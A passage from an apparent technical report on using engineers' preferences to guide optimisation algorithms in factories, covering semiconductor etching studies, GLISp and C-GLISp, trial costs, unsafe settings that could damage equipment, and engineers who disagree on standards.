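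The result is a limited guide for real factories. Kanarik and colleagues found point C by repeating the game hundreds of times, and they do not know how to recognise it in advance. The saving also depended on which engineer and which algorithm worked together. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the abstract of a later talk about the study, calls the virtual environment "not precisely predictive".

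The study also involved no preference queries. The engineers designed recipes, and the algorithms received a numerical distance from the target. The dollar figures measure the engineers' effort by the cost of the trials they used and exclude their hours and salaries.

### When trials cost more than answers

At Kanarik and colleagues' prices, a 50-trial search by comparison, the length used in Zhu and colleagues' studies, would cost 100,000 dollars in trials if each recipe were a separate batch. If each comparison took 5 minutes, as assumed earlier for a pair of patients, the 49 comparisons would take an engineer about 4 hours. Even at 200 dollars an hour, the engineer's time would add less than 1% to the cost.

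Answering queries was the main burden for doctors, but the number of queries hardly matters in a process like this one. A method that needs few answers but two new trials for each answer could be a poor choice. De Witte and colleagues conclude the same from their own experience and suggest counting trials rather than comparisons. They also propose asking for complete rankings.

Suppose an engineer etches four new wafers in one batch and ranks them together with the best wafer so far. The five wafers have 120 possible orders, so the ranking can provide up to 6.9 bits of information. The batch costs 5,000 dollars, and the engineer can sort the five results with at most seven comparisons. Four separate rounds of GLISp would cost 8,000 dollars and provide at most 4 bits if the engineer always has a preference. However, the program has to choose all four recipes in the batch before it has any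 results, while GLISp can use each result to choose the next recipe.

Slow processes make this choice more important. Each of Zhu and colleagues' reactor trials simulated up to 48 hours, so 50 trials on a real reactor could take 100 days. In that time, raw materials, weather and equipment wear can all change the product. The engineer might then prefer a new batch because the ingredients were better, and the program would treat that preference as evidence for the new settings. Repeating the best setting from time to time would reveal such changes, but each repeat would require another trial.

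### Settings that damage equipment

Some settings can damage the machine as well as ruin a batch. GLISp's distance term can lead it to try settings at the far end of a range, as in the example with δ = 1. The engineer therefore has to choose ranges in which every combination of settings is safe. This is harder than choosing a safe range for each setting, because a reactor may tolerate a high temperature or a fast feed but not both.

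Zhu and colleagues suggest stopping a trial when the plant becomes unstable. The engineer can still compare trials, for example by preferring the one that ran longer before stopping. This works in a simulator or on a plant with a reliable emergency stop. *C-GLISp* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2021) extends the method to limits that nobody can write down beforehand by having the engineer also judge whether each result was feasible and satisfactory.

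Roveda and colleagues collected six judgements per bead for a similar purpose. Their program estimated the chance that a setting would be acceptable on each criterion, and added a penalty if the chance fell below 50%. Even so, trial 10 failed all six criteria, after trial 7 had failed only four. Like ROIAL with its gaits, the program has to try some bad settings before it can learn to avoid them. A bad sealant setting produces a messy bead, but a setting that cracked a reactor would end the experiment.

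### Engineers with different standards

Each of the preference studies with a human judge seems to have relied on one person's standards, so none shows whether two engineers would choose the same result. Kanarik and colleagues compared engineers, but all the engineers worked towards the same written target, so the differences in cost reflect skill at reaching that target rather than disagreement about what it should be.

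Suppose one engineer prefers applying sealant at 60 millimetres per second because the bead is more even, and a colleague on the next shift prefers 80 because the job finishes sooner. If these were the only two answers, GLISp would give both speeds the same value, because it cannot satisfy both preferences and minimizes the weights. The learned function would then match neither engineer's view, as happens when doctors disagree.

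Factories can quickly check whether their engineers apply the same standard, because they can keep the parts they make. Before a search starts, several engineers could independently compare the same 20 pairs of old samples, which would take each of them less than two hours at 5 minutes a pair. If they often disagree, they need to agree on a standard before the search, because more trials will not resolve the disagreement.

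### Evidence from working factories

None of the studies described here documents a factory using preference-based reinforcement learning in regular production. The sealing robot worked on a test rig and the block-pushing robot in a laboratory, and both learned fixed settings rather than policies. De Witte and colleagues noted in December 2025 that only a few studies had tested even preference-based optimisation with a human operator, because most researchers compute the answers from a known formula.

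Companies have come closer to production with other kinds of expert input, such as the corrections to Physical Intelligence's box-assembling robots. Lam Research's *AI for IC process technology development* (2023) says the company was bringing the etching study's lessons into its development work. Those lessons are about when an engineer should hand over to an algorithm that already has a numerical target.
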